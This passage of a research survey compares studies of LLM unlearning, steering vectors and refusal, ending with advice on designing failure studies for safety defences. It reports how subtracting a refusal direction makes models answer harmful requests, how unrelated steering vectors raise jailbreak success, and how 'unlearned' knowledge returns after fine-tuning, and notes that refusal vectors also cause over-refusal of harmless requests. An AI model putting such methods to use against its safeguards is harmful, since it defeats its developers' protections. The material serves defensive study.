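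The two accounts are close relatives. In both, unlearning breaks things that many texts share, and any similar text can mend them.

### Hiding a fact instead of erasing it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose instead, in *Erase or Hide?*, that unlearning leaves the fact in the model and suppresses it. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1 has an influence of +0.2. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences, whereas hiding it would add negative ones. When they unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama 3.2 3B, the negative influences grew much more than the positive ones shrank for most of the methods they tried. They call the neurons that add this negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons".

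To test the idea, the researchers modified Gradient Difference by penalizing changes to the neurons with negative influence, so that the method could not easily build a counterweight. They changed nothing else about the method, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between rival methods. The table shows accuracy on the celebrity facts after three kinds of further training. Each question had three options, and they tested only facts that the model got wrong after unlearning.

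| Further training | Gradient Difference | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the unlearned facts | 48.1% | 14.8% |
| 30% of the unlearned facts | 54.8% | 14.3% |
| 1,000 unrelated instructions | 33.3% | 13.3% |

The test uses only facts that the model got wrong, so its starting accuracy is zero and almost any change to the model would raise it. A model that made new guesses would score about 33%. The scores of 48.1% and 54.8% are therefore evidence that knowledge returned, while the 33.3% after unrelated training could come from guessing alone.

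Accuracy *below* chance is a more telling sign of hidden knowledge. Yang and colleagues measured whether the model favoured the correct answer or a random wrong one at each layer. After Gradient Difference, it favoured the correct answer only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, while a model with no knowledge would favour it half the time. The model must still carry information about the right answer to avoid it that reliably. With the penalty, the figure was close to 50%.

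Counterweights can't fully explain why some unlearning can be undone. For a second set of facts, about invented authors, the score measured how closely the model's wording matched the true answer. With the penalty, that score still rose from 18% to 32% after training on a tenth of the facts, compared with a rise from 19% to 45% without it. After unrelated training, the penalty made no difference to the score on these facts. Also, negative influences grow when unlearning is reversible, but that doesn't prove that their growth causes the reversal. A direct test would be to switch off the suspected neurons in an unlearned model and see whether the facts return.

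Broken concepts and counterweights could also occur in the same run, but they lead to different predictions about further training. If unlearning has broken shared concepts, training on text that uses those concepts should restore the facts best. A fragile counterweight might stop working after almost any further training.

### Can looking inside settle it?

If a model's outputs can't show whether unlearning suppressed knowledge or removed it, the next step is to inspect the model's activations. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this for image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. They used seven methods to make classifiers unlearn one class of image, then compared the resulting models with ten trained from scratch without that class.

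The main measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which pairs of images two networks represent as alike. A score of 1 means the pattern is the same in both. Using ten retrained models shows how much the score varies from retraining alone. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. Every unlearned model scored below that range, including several that no longer recognised any image of the class.

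The researchers then retrained some of the models on just five images of the forgotten class and counted how many epochs (passes through the training images) it took for accuracy on that class to reach 90%.

| Model | Similarity to retrained models | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
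| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | Not reached |

The POUR-D and SSD models fit the paper's argument. They seemed to have forgotten the class, but they differed internally from retrained models and recovered the class early, while still recognising most other images. The SCRUB model recovered fastest, but by then it misclassified all the other classes, so its speed is weak evidence of what it had kept.

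The Amnesiac method is the awkward case. It was by far the least like a retrained model, and it never recovered. A network can evidently differ from a retrained one because unlearning has scrambled it, without keeping anything that an attacker could use. Among the four methods there is no steady relationship between similarity and speed of recovery. Yong and colleagues are careful about the opposite inference, and say that a model inside the normal range has not been shown to have forgotten. The table suggests equal care with models outside it. Activations can reveal that unlearning did something other than retraining would have done. To find out whether the knowledge can return, somebody has to try to bring it back. (Language models may also behave differently from image classifiers, and three runs per method is not many.)

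### Why some facts resist

The comparisons so far have treated each set of facts as a whole, but within a single run, a model unlearns some facts and keeps others. Studies of this difference mostly measure whether unlearning works at all, which is a separate question from whether it lasts.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that facts that appear often in a model's training data are harder to unlearn. They invented 10,000 people with random birthdays, employers and other details, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. The training data included ten times as many biographies for one group of people as for another. The models also learned to answer questions about other people, and then answered about 80% of questions correctly for both groups.

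The team then made the models unlearn the answers to questions such as where a person worked. With Gradient Ascent, which trains the model to make the correct answer less likely, the smallest model's score on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. Judged by those questions alone, unlearning would have seemed equally successful for both. But when the team had the model continue a biography from its opening, its accuracy in naming the employer was about 20 points higher for the frequent group.

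Because the facts were random, the groups differed in little besides repetition, which makes this close to a controlled experiment. But the extra biographies used new wordings, so the frequent facts also appeared in more varied forms. This variety may matter as much as repetition, since there could be more ways to retrieve a fact learned in many forms.

Larger models lost the answers more completely but kept more of the biographies, so the question test became more misleading as model size increased. Refusal training was the exception to the frequency effect. Krishnan and colleagues taught the models to answer "I don't know", but the models forgot almost nothing, as the biography score never fell below 98% for either group.

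The frequency effect also appeared in OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data is public. The team counted how often related terms, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that data. Common facts survived unlearning better than rare ones. Even when the model stopped giving the right answer, it could still confirm the common facts almost perfectly in a true-or-false test. However, the effect of frequency is hard to isolate with real facts. France appears more often than Nauru, but the model has also learned far more about France, which could help the fact about its capital survive unlearning.

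Such differences can distort comparisons of unlearning methods. In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated unlearning with different random selections of samples. A method called NPO usually did better than Gradient Difference, but Gradient Difference did better for some selections.

### Early and late pathways

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference inside the model before any unlearning. They used a small Llama model that had learned facts about fictional authors. For each fact, they extracted a circuit, the set of connections between the model's parts that matter most for producing the answer. Like LOCA, the method estimates importance from slopes instead of testing every change.

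They first searched for a set of facts that unlearning removed easily and another that it failed to remove, repeating the search five times and keeping only facts that turned up every time. Each set provided a reference circuit. Any other fact then gets a difficulty score:

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

where s_E and s_H are the similarities of its circuit to the easy and the hard reference. A fact with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is fairly easy.

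The score predicted how well unlearning worked. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 61.1 out of 100 on facts scored as easy, 57.8 on the standard selection and 43.7 on facts scored as hard. The reference sets came from Gradient Difference alone, but the gap also appeared with the three other methods, so the score reflects more than the peculiarities of one method.

The next table shows how often certain connections appeared in the circuits of easy and hard facts. The model's processing blocks are numbered from 0 to 15.

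| Connection | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Input to block 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| Block 5 to block 7 | 66.6% | 48.0% |
| Block 2 to block 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| Block 6 to block 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Block 9 to output | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| Block 10 to output | 37.3% | 45.3% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that easy facts use shorter pathways in the earlier part of the model, and hard facts use longer pathways nearer the output. The evidence for the difference in location is fairly good, although the connections in the table are among those with the largest differences, and all of them occur in both groups. The evidence for the difference in length is weaker, because the table gives counts for single connections rather than whole pathways, and a connection from block 9 straight to the output skips several blocks. They also found that easy facts rely more on a few heavily shared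 connections, while hard facts are spread over many rarely used ones. This may be the more useful clue, because unlearning could remove an easy fact by changing only a few connections.

Frequency might explain this pattern, and the researchers report no check for it. They did check that the difficulty score was unrelated to text length (the correlation was −0.02), and they found no common topic in the wording. The choice of data removes the most obvious version of the problem, since the authors in it are fictitious, so none is famous, and fine-tuning normally passes over every question the same number of times.

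Facts about invented authors can still be made of more or less common elements. Feng and colleagues studied the same collection of invented authors using their own difficulty score. They add small random changes to a model's weights and measure how much the probability of a text shifts, on the theory that a text whose probability barely moves is firmly stored. Texts of above-average frequency, and texts the model already assigned a high probability, scored as harder to unlearn, while those with rare words or complicated sentences scored as easier. The circuit study shows a faint sign of the same pattern, since the word "genre" occurred 45 times in the hard facts and 28 times in the easy ones. A model can often guess an author's genre without remembering anything about the author.

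Cheng and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.27) between the two difficulty scores. If frequency were behind both, they should rise and fall together, so this counts against frequency as the main explanation, though only indirectly, because neither score measures frequency itself. The result is also a problem for both papers, since each score is supposed to identify the facts that are hard to unlearn. The scores may measure different kinds of difficulty. Feng and colleagues checked theirs against the number of training steps needed to unlearn a fact, using ten samples from each of two datasets, while Cheng and colleagues checked theirs against how much remained after unlearning.

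Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies would allow a proper test, because the researchers decide how often each fact appears. If the frequent facts used later pathways, repetition could be producing both the pathways and the resistance to unlearning. If facts that are hard to unlearn used later pathways even among facts repeated equally often, something other than frequency would have to explain the link. A relearning test on the same models would show whether the facts hardest to unlearn also return fastest.

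## When do steering vectors work, do nothing or backfire?

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so there is no weight change for further training to undo. But a steering vector may have no effect, or may improve behaviour on average while making it worse on some prompts. LOCA can choose different changes for each jailbreak, whereas the same steering vector has to work on every prompt.

### Differences that add up or cancel

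The usual recipe starts with *N* prompts, each with one answer that shows the target behaviour (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). Researchers run the model on both versions of each prompt, record the activation *a* at one layer, and average the differences:

s = (1/*N*) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

The "difference of means" steering vector *s* is the mean activation at a chosen layer for one kind of answer minus the mean for the other. Steering replaces each activation *a* at that layer with *a* + λ*s*, where λ sets the strength.

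Suppose an activation had only two numbers and there were three prompts.

| | Differences agree | Differences disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Prompt 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Prompt 3 | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| Steering vector (average) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Average length of the differences | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Length of the steering vector | 3.0 | 1.4 |

In the left-hand column, the vector is nearly as long as the differences it came from. In the right-hand column, the differences are just as long, but the third cancels much of the other two, so the vector is less than half their length. This vector also backfires on prompt 3, pushing it one step to the right when it should move three steps to the left.

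### A third of questions move the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this recipe on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as willingness to accept a change to the model's goals. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much steering raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the score for the other answer.

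The average effect was positive, but about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. A vector that had nothing to do with the behaviour would push about half the questions the wrong way, so 50% is no better than chance. (Any drop in the relative score counts, however small, so the model often gives the same answer as before.)

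Braun and colleagues built training examples for steering vectors in seven ways, with or without an instruction, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors worked about equally well, even though they often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of example tended to be hard with the others.

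A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, found that 150 examples were enough for most behaviours, giving a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 examples.

### Two signs of a reliable vector

The first predictor Braun and colleagues found is agreement, measured as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. In the invented example, agreement is 0.97 on the left and 0.45 on the right. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement and moved fewer of their questions the wrong way.

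The second is separation. They drew a line through the mean activation for each kind of answer and measured how far apart the two groups lie along it:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two means, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the means are +1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and about 2% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, assuming the groups are bell-shaped. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% of each group does. When the groups overlap that much, a fixed shift along the line can't reliably turn one kind of activation into the other.

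The thesis shows that both predictors are statistically significant across the 36 behaviours, and that cancellation happens in the real model. The individual differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

Braun also trained ordinary classifiers on the activations, and these separated the two kinds of answer almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This does not show that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that steering merely uses the wrong direction, because with only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a classifier can nearly always separate the examples it was trained on.

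High agreement also doesn't seem to be enough to make steering reliable. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but steering still moved the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the kind of prompt. One likely reason is that a shared instruction changes every pair in the same way, which raises agreement without capturing the behaviour any better. The test questions all used the original format, though, which may have favoured vectors trained on it. Braun says the thesis establishes correlation, not causation, and suggests that agreement and reliable steering may both result from the model representing a behaviour along a single direction.

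### When the output step can read a concept

Billa predicts the success of steering from something else, whether the model's own output step can already read the concept at a given layer. Normally only the last layer's activations go through this step, which gives every possible next token a score. Billa applies it to earlier layers too and defines linear accessibility as:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top-scoring token at layer ℓ is correct

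For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France". A second measure, A_mlp, is the same share after a small trained network adjusts the activations. Together, the two measures define three regimes.

| A_mlp | A_lin | Interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept isn't there yet | No steering method works |
| High | Low | The concept is there, but the output step can't read it | Difference of means fails, though other methods might work |
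| High | High | The output step can read the concept | Difference of means works |

At layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, five groups of facts and word puzzles were all in the middle regime, with A_mlp above 0.7 and A_lin at zero. Steering had almost no effect near that layer and worked only in later ones.

Billa attributes the middle regime to nonlinear encoding, meaning that no single direction captures the concept. That may be too strong, because a simple linear probe could tell prompts with the target answer from the rest more than 93% of the time at every layer, including those where steering failed. The information was available along some direction, but not one that the output step uses. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to steer. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.4 percentage points,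 compared with 35 points at the layer with the highest A_lin.

Accessibility and the effect of steering both tend to rise in later layers, so depth is a confounder. Their rank correlation across all layers and groups was 0.78. A different kind of correlation, adjusted for depth, was 0.51, so depth probably explains part of the relationship but not all of it.

### The same analysis with and without matching

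Billa's larger claim is that accessibility predicts which *concepts* can be steered at all. The first attempt to show this failed. Across groups of prompts that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation between accessibility and the effect of steering was only 0.18 (p = 0.54). A correlation at least that strong would occur by chance more than half the time. Taken alone, this result would suggest that accessibility is useless for choosing what to steer.

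The groups were poorly suited to comparison. The arithmetic vector came from 74 prompts with the answer "9" and pushed the model towards that answer, while the analogy vector came from only three prompts and pushed it towards "dark". The geography group's accessibility was an average over prompts about capitals, continents and languages, but its vector pushed only towards "Spanish". Differences like these can affect how well steering works, or how well it can be measured, however the model represents the concept.

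Billa then built 25 matched families of prompts. Each family had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", with about 22 items per answer and the same sentence templates for both. In the 24 families suitable for testing, a concept's highest accessibility correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. On Gemma, for example, the continent family had an accessibility of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. For "ancient" and "modern", both figures were zero.

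Matching may not fully explain why the correlation rose from 0.18. Half of the matched families had an accessibility of 0.1 or less on Gemma, and steering did little for most of them. A cluster of concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no effect can easily raise a correlation. The five unmatched groups that the paper describes in detail had accessibility between 0.28 and 0.71, so none of them were like that.

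Billa repeated the analysis without the matched families at or below 0.1.

| Model | All matched families | Only those above 0.1 | Families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

For Gemma, 0.52 may be the fairer correlation to compare with 0.18, but it could be due to chance because there are only 12 families. Pythia's correlation falls by about as much. The two Qwen models and Llama 8B give much better evidence that matching revealed a real relationship, because their correlations persist without the easy cases.

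Accessibility can mislead even in a matched family. The even-or-odd family had an accessibility of 0.27 on Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. When Billa put the steering vector through the output step, "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens. The model could often name the right answer, but the difference between the two groups of prompts didn't point towards "odd".

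### Four kinds of failed prompt

Accessibility describes a whole concept, so it can't explain why steering works on one prompt and fails on another. Billa took the prompts where the model's top answer was not the target and grouped them by five measurements of their activations. The percentages in the table come from the three unmatched groups with enough examples.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations look like | Billa's advice |
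|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | They lie on the wrong side of the steering line | The model probably doesn't know the answer |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | They match those of successful prompts | Look at the next few answers, since the right one ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | A tiny random change has a large effect on the output | Try a neighbouring layer |
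| Low engagement | About 10% | They barely react to changes and contain little of the concept | The model isn't processing the prompt |

The most common type of failure may reflect the model's knowledge more than steering, because a vector can't bring out a capital city the model never learned. Prompts in the second type looked like successes on every measurement taken, so they must have failed because of something Billa didn't measure. Comparing successes with failures can therefore miss the cause. Sorting prompts by computer also produces groups even when no natural ones exist, and these groups were only moderately distinct.

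### Do the predictors carry over to refusal?

Most of Billa's evidence concerns single words rather than whole responses such as refusals. The paper's demonstration on refusal used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 made the model answer harmful requests, while subtracting it at the first layer changed nothing. Across the eight layers tested, steering worked better where the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts more accurately (correlation 0.945).

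That measure is closer to Braun's separation than to linear accessibility, so the demonstration provides little evidence on whether accessibility predicts refusal steering. The demonstration also weakened refusal, whereas a safety intervention would need to strengthen it.

Accessibility may not carry over well to steering refusal, judging by one of the matched families. For the words "dangerous" and "safe", accessibility on Gemma was zero and steering had almost no effect. Yet Ball and colleagues successfully steered several models with vectors that got much of their effect from a harmfulness direction. An accessibility of zero means that the model isn't about to produce the word "dangerous", but the model may still represent danger in a way that affects whether it refuses.

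### Refusal is easy to strengthen and hard to aim

When researchers add a refusal vector, the usual problem is that the model also refuses harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 6. A disguised request for a weapon scores 4, and a question about how to kill a computer process scores 5. A vector that adds 3 makes the model refuse both, and one that adds 1.5 makes it refuse only the harmless question. No strength makes it refuse only the harmful one. (Later layers can react differently to the two prompts, so real models are less rigid than this.)

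*OPIUM* (2026) measured this trade-off in Qwen 2.5 7B, using 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. It also tested a form of steering modified to protect the harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| Modified steering | 27.5% | 61.3% |

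The ordinary vector reduced harmful answers by about 18 percentage points and full answers to harmless requests by about the same amount. The modified version raised full answers to harmless requests above their original rate, but lost nearly three-quarters of the reduction in harmful answers. It helped much less on Llama 3.1 8B, where full answers to harmless requests rose only from 39.0% to 41.0%.

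Choosing a different refusal vector may not stop steering from making a model refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 refusal vectors from prompts as different as hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The vectors were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But as steering strength increased, every vector made the model refuse more harmful *and* more harmless requests, in nearly the same proportions. The choice of vector mainly changed the style of the refusal. For example, one vector led the model to cite a policy, while another led it to ask for missing information.

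The test set was unusually well suited to this question because steering had equal room to improve the model's responses and to make them worse. It had 50 harmful requests that the model normally refused and 50 that it answered, plus 50 harmless requests that it refused and 50 that it answered. If the test had used only the harmful requests, all 11 vectors would have looked like successes.

Another approach is to steer only when a prompt seems to need it. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested a version that adds the vector only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference pattern. It measured effects on nine areas of safety and found that this condition usually reduced side effects without making steering less effective. The condition worked less well for reducing social bias, because those prompts were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set it, so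 steering switched on when it should have stayed off.

Their experiments only removed refusal. They did not try to strengthen it, partly because earlier work had shown that this leads to blanket refusal, and partly because their models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. They therefore did not test whether the condition would help keep a refusal vector from making models refuse harmless requests.

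### Vectors that weaken safety by accident

Steering can also damage refusal when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) computed two vectors from harmless examples. One made models more willing to comply, and the other made them write in JSON, a standard data format. Both worked as intended, but they also made the models answer harmful requests more often.

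For Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, but raised harmful answers to plain requests from 2% to 38.5%. For Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector increased the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but harmful answers also rose from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 77% without steering to 95% with the compliance vector.

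Xiong and colleagues think that steering changes how a response begins. They compared the probabilities of each token with and without steering and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the opening words. The result is expected for the compliance vector, which Xiong and colleagues computed from the openings of refusals and compliant answers. It is more interesting for the JSON vector, because a reply in JSON normally opens with a bracket instead of an apology, which may be enough to get past a refusal that depends on the first word.

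Xiong and colleagues also suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector. But 58.2% crossed with the JSON vector, which did less damage to safety, so crossing can't fully explain the damage. A better test would check whether the harmful requests that the steered model answered crossed more often than those it still refused. The experiment also needs a random vector as a control, because even random directions weakened refusal in earlier work that they cite.

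Side effects can also differ between models. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting the text they were given, Llama 3.1 8B became partly jailbroken and more biased, even when they applied the vector conditionally. Its stated political views also shifted to the right, while Gemma 2 2B's shifted to the left.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict some of this damage. They steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then measured attack success rates. These rose by as much as 57 percentage points and fell by as much as 50, but on plain requests they usually changed by less than 15.

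A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect on refusal. Steering towards sycophancy weakened refusal, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights strengthened it. The vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction was a better guide. In five of the six models, this overlap had a correlation of between −0.92 and −0.95 with the change in success rate for one simple jailbreak, though the smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear relationship. The vector against LGBTQ rights appeared to improve safety, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts in the Qwen models, a drawback it shares with ordinary refusal vectors.

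Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, but this reduced the average effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. With the same simple jailbreak on Qwen 14B, for instance, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore seems to cause only a small part of the damage directly, even though it predicts the damage very well.

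Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may involve several directions, of which they removed only one, or later layers may turn what is left of the vector back into a change in refusal. Removing several refusal directions at once would test the first explanation, and tracking the refusal signal through the later layers would test the second.

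## How should a comparison of successes and failures be designed?

Many doubts about experiments on refusal, unlearning and steering come from how researchers chose and compared their cases, and better planning could have prevented them. Suppose a developer wants to know why a defence stops most role-play prompts but lets some through. Several of the developer's choices will be fair only if they are made before seeing any results.

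### The contrast and the unit

"Why did the defence fail?" is too vague to test. A testable question says which success the failure is being compared with, and that determines which prompts are needed. To explain why a model answered a request in role-play but refused the plain version, researchers need pairs of prompts that make the same request in plain and role-play form. To explain why one role-play prompt got through and another didn't, they need role-play prompts with both outcomes.

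The contrast being studied usually determines the unit of comparison. If the study compares prompts, 20 responses to one prompt are one case observed 20 times. A good unit is something the developer could repeat from scratch. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, has made only one attempt. A second attempt would have to start again without using anything learned from the first.

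### Collecting both outcomes

The political scientist Barbara Geddes described a common mistake, called selection on the outcome, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries and found little sign of a link.

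Epidemiologists also choose cases by outcome, but they include both outcomes. A case-control study recruits people with a disease and comparable people without it, then compares their histories. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that 647 of 649 men with lung cancer were smokers, as were 622 of 649 men without it. Although nearly all the men in both groups smoked, only two of those with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Smokers' odds of being in the cancer group were about 14 times non-smokers' odds, an odds ratio calculated as (647 × 27) / (2 × 622).

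The odds ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how many successes the researcher collects. In the earlier example, with role-play in 90 of 100 failures and 40 of 100 successes, it is (90 × 60) / (10 × 40) = 13.5. With 900 successes instead of 100, it is still (90 × 540) / (10 × 360) = 13.5, even though a much smaller share of the role-play prompts in the sample got through. A researcher can therefore use a case-control sample to estimate how strongly a feature is associated with failure, but not how often the defence fails, unless they know what share of each outcome they collected.

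Comparing every failure with a random sample of successes saves a lot of work when failures are rare. If a defence fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts will produce about 100 failures. The developer can study all of these alongside a few hundred randomly chosen successes and ignore the other successes.

The successes have to come from the same source as the failures. If the failures came from paid attackers and the successes from ordinary users, role-play would look dangerous simply because attackers use it more.

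Studying only successes has a similar weakness. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 100 successful runs by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools). The detector flagged the steps in failed runs that differed most from the usual pattern. It located errors better than large models asked to find them, but Yeh and colleagues warn that an unusual step is not necessarily a cause of failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that successful runs provide no information about which error was decisive. Its method also learns from failed runs, without labels on individual steps, and gets better results.

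### What to keep equal

| Keep equal | How | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Put the same request in both versions | Topic or severity |
| The attempts | Use the same number and the same sampling settings | Extra chances to fail |
| Damage to general ability | Try several strengths and compare methods at the same loss on ordinary tasks | One method was free to break more of the model |
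| Strength of the test | Run a small pilot and choose a test with mixed outcomes | The test was too easy or too hard to reveal a difference |

Unlearning studies often break the third rule, for example by stopping one method at a 0.1% rise in error and its rivals at 3%.

The last rule matters because researchers can't use an attack that works on every model to tell a good defence from a bad one. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. This campaign is nine times as likely to find nothing on an acceptable model as on an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If it broke 90% of both, it would be equally likely to find nothing on either, so finding nothing wouldn't help researchers tell which kind of model they had. To estimate these rates, researchers need a positive control, which here is a model already known to have the weakness.

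A comparison can also keep too much equal. If role-play weakens the defence partly by making prompts longer, comparing prompts of the same length removes that part of its effect. This helps to explain a failure because it shows what role-play does apart from length, but someone who wants to know how much danger role-play adds in practice should let the length vary. The developer should also avoid matching prompts on the harm signal in their activations, since role-play may work by lowering that signal.

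### Crossing factors that may interact

The effect of one factor can depend on another, which testing them one at a time would miss. Kwon tested every combination of two possible influences on refusal, whether a request is harmful and whether it sounds alarming, with 120 prompts for each. The table shows how often a small Qwen model refused.

| | Alarming wording | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
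| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests | 59% | 8% |

If Kwon had tested only harmful requests, the conclusion would have been that alarming words make no difference. The model refused every harmful request, so alarming words could not increase refusals. On SmolLM2, which refuses less often, they raised refusals of harmful requests from 59% to 66%. Testing only harmless requests would have made alarming words seem to matter enormously. However, the two groups of harmless prompts came from different collections, so part of the 51-point gap between them may reflect other differences in style. Both groups of harmful prompts came from the same collection, which makes them the fairer comparison.

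*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale. It studied changes meant to make agents more capable, not safer, but the design would work for safety too. It tested combinations of task, model, computing budget, "skill" (written advice added to the prompt) and "harness" (the software that connects the model to its tools), which took 718,848 runs. An 18-word skill that asked for the shortest possible answer raised one model's score by 66.2 points with a minimal harness, but by only 2.2 points with a harness that set the answer format and fed back errors. A study with only one harness would have found either a large benefit or a very small one, depending on which harness it used.

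The effect of a safety intervention can depend on other factors, as when the effect of distillation on planted backdoors depended on the size of the model. But four factors with four levels each make 256 combinations, so most researchers will have to test all combinations of only the factors they expect to interact, and report what they held fixed.

### Testing matched pairs

Suppose the developer writes each of 200 harmful requests in two versions, one that uses role-play and one of the same length that uses harmless padding instead. The defence fails only on the role-play version for 40 requests and only on the padded version for 15. Of the other 145 requests, it fails on both versions of, say, 30 and on neither version of 115.

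| | Fails on padded version | Holds on padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on role-play version | 30 | 40 |
| Holds on role-play version | 15 | 115 |

McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

If the version made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would then happen in only about one in a thousand experiments.

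The statistic leaves out the 145 agreeing pairs because they don't help to tell role-play from padding. A request may get through both ways because it is mild, or neither way because it is blatant. The number of agreeing pairs does affect the difference in failure rates, which is 12.5 percentage points here (35% against 22.5%). With 2,000 requests and the same 55 disagreements, the statistic would be unchanged but the difference would be only 1.25 points.

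An unpaired test would give about 7.6 instead of 11.4. Pairing strengthens the evidence because each request serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between requests don't add noise to the result.

Two methods can tie in McNemar's test and still succeed on different cases. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple predictor based on word counts at finding where 163 agent runs went wrong. GPT-4.1 found 57% of the errors that the simple predictor missed, but the test statistic is zero because each method was right alone on 46 runs. Both were right on another 36, for a total of 82 each.

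Some disagreements come from random sampling. The developer can estimate how many by running the same version twice and counting the disagreements. A better method is to sample several responses from each version and compare the two versions' failure rates on each request.

### Cases that are not independent

McNemar's test treats the 200 pairs as independent. If the developer wrote them from eight templates, 25 from each, a quirk in one template could affect 25 results at once. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

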